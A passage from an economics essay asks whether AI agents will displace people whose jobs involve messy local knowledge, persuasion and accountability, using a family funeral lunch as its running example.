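Some of these jobs are messy for reasons that don't apply to the lunch. The head of engineering has to be in the factory, and the radiologist's patients are in the hospital, so neither job is done entirely by keyboard and phone. Garicano's other examples come closer, such as the consultant who has to handle a client's office politics and the product manager who translates between engineers and sales staff.

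Neither Aschenbrenner nor Catalini thinks a job is safe just because it is hard to describe. Aschenbrenner expects an agent to pick up a company's context the way a recruit does, and Catalini thinks machines will match human intuition within a decade. The freelance results from UCLA also count against the idea that such jobs are safe, since clients began to give less weight to experience, although freelance projects are usually much better defined than a factory manager's work.

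Garicano raises another objection in his own letter. He notes that better companies usually come from founding new ones rather than transforming old ones, and gives the example of Base44, which made software for building apps. Its founder hired no employees, had Claude write 90% of the front-end code, and sold the company for $80 million. Base44 had no separate sales and engineering teams, so it needed nobody to translate between them. Much of the mess in office work comes from people having to work together, so a company with fewer people has less of it.

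A family can't do the same with its relatives, because the uncles and the widow are the reason for the lunch. Whoever arranges it has to deal with them.

Garicano also concedes that messy work protects people's jobs better than checking AI output does. He expects that as error rates fall, even cautious fields will switch to unsupervised AI unless the law requires a person. His case for people in messy jobs depends on what they know about the place, how well they can get others to cooperate, and whether someone has to be accountable for the result. Some customers also prefer to deal with a person.

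### Could records and sensors replace local knowledge?

The head of engineering knows which machine jams in hot weather and which foreman has to hear about a plan before his colleagues. An AI agent could learn about the machine from a temperature sensor and a maintenance log. The foreman's pride is harder to record, but the agent might infer it from a year of emails.

As companies record more meetings and calls, those records will replace more of this knowledge. But an agent can still overlook information in its records, as the shop manager Luna did with its late employee.

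Recording can also make people say less. An aunt might tell a planner over the phone that one of the uncles drinks, but keep quiet if she knows that an agent is storing the call. Or she might say more to a machine because she trusts it more than a stranger who could gossip. A better sensor won't change the fact that local knowledge depends partly on whom people are willing to tell.

The same applies to getting people to cooperate. The Chinese borrowers took promises to a scripted AI less seriously than promises to a person, though newer systems are far more persuasive. If the restaurant also uses an agent to take bookings, nobody there will feel awkward about refusing a machine, but the foreman and the uncles will still be people.

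### Who answers for the result

When a lawyer reviews a contract that AI drafted, signs it and takes responsibility for it, she is still the one supplying the legal service, as Silicon Continent points out. If the contract is wrong, the client knows whom to sue, and the lawyer could lose her licence.

But whoever is accountable for the work doesn't have to check it, and can be a company rather than a person. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false statement although no employee had approved it. A company can accept liability for a million lunches planned by an agent without employing a person for each one. The need for accountability therefore guarantees that some company or person will be responsible for the agent's work, but not that every planner will have a job.

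Insurance could take over part of the role. In the break-even example, a spoiled lunch costs the family $2,000, so an agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong causes an average loss of $20 per lunch. An insurer could cover that for perhaps $25. The planner's check costs $30 and prevents only $14 of the loss, so a family that cared only about money would buy the insurance and skip the check.

The insurer would need to know the error rate to set a price, so it would pay people to check a sample of bookings. It might also require a human check for risky cases, such as lunches after a burial. Money can't make up for every mistake, and the widow would rather have a good lunch than $2,000. Insurance also gives nobody a reason to prevent the mistake unless careless companies pay higher premiums.

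Lawmakers could reduce the need for people by letting AI agents sign documents on a company's behalf, or preserve it by requiring a human signature on work that AI already does well. Garicano thinks notaries in continental Europe survive because their lobby protects them, not because modern technology requires them. Such rules can last a long time and keep people employed, but that isn't evidence that human involvement improves the work.

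### Customers who want a person

According to IT Business Net, 38% of American job seekers have dropped out of a hiring process because it included an AI interview. In the Philippine experiment, only about 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to the AI.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Someone who applies for thirty jobs and gives up on one counts towards the 38%, whereas the 5% comes from a single interview. People may also act differently when they need a job from how they say they would in a survey. Both figures come from hiring, where applicants may fear that a machine will judge them unfairly, so they are only a rough guide to how a family would feel about a machine arranging a funeral lunch.

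Garicano expects work that depends on empathy and care to become a luxury good, which people will buy more of as AI makes other things cheaper. Tastes could also shift away from human help, since people who grow up with agents may find it odd to pay a stranger to call a restaurant. Both could happen at once, with most families using an agent and a few paying extra for a planner who comes to the house.

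AI has also created new reasons to require people to appear in person. Some job candidates have used AI to cheat in interviews or to pose as another person, so employers such as Google, Cisco and McKinsey have gone back to meeting applicants face to face, according to IT Business Net. A restaurant that receives fake bookings from AI agents might similarly ask the son to come in and pay the deposit. Better ways of proving identity online could make these in-person checks unnecessary.

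### Adding information or only signing

A person in the loop may know something the agent doesn't, or may only be there to give permission. The son adds information when he says the burial ends at two, but he is only giving permission when he taps "approve" on a deposit without reading the terms.

A company can find out whether its reviewers are catching mistakes or only taking the blame for them by recording how often they change something and whether the change improves the result. It can also include a few items with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch. A lawyer who signs 200 contracts in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She will catch few mistakes at that pace, but because she signed, the client can blame her for the ones she had no time to find.

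Claude Code's users seem to have noticed the difference. As they gained experience, they gave up many of the approvals but interrupted the agent more, most often to tell it something. Programmers can do this safely because they can run the code to see whether it works, whereas the son can't test the lunch in advance. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

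Having to sign can make a person hesitate before spending £1,426 on catering, and the signature records who agreed to what, even if the signer contributes no information. But a spending limit, an insurer or a change in the law could replace most of that. A person's knowledge is harder to replace as long as nobody has recorded it.
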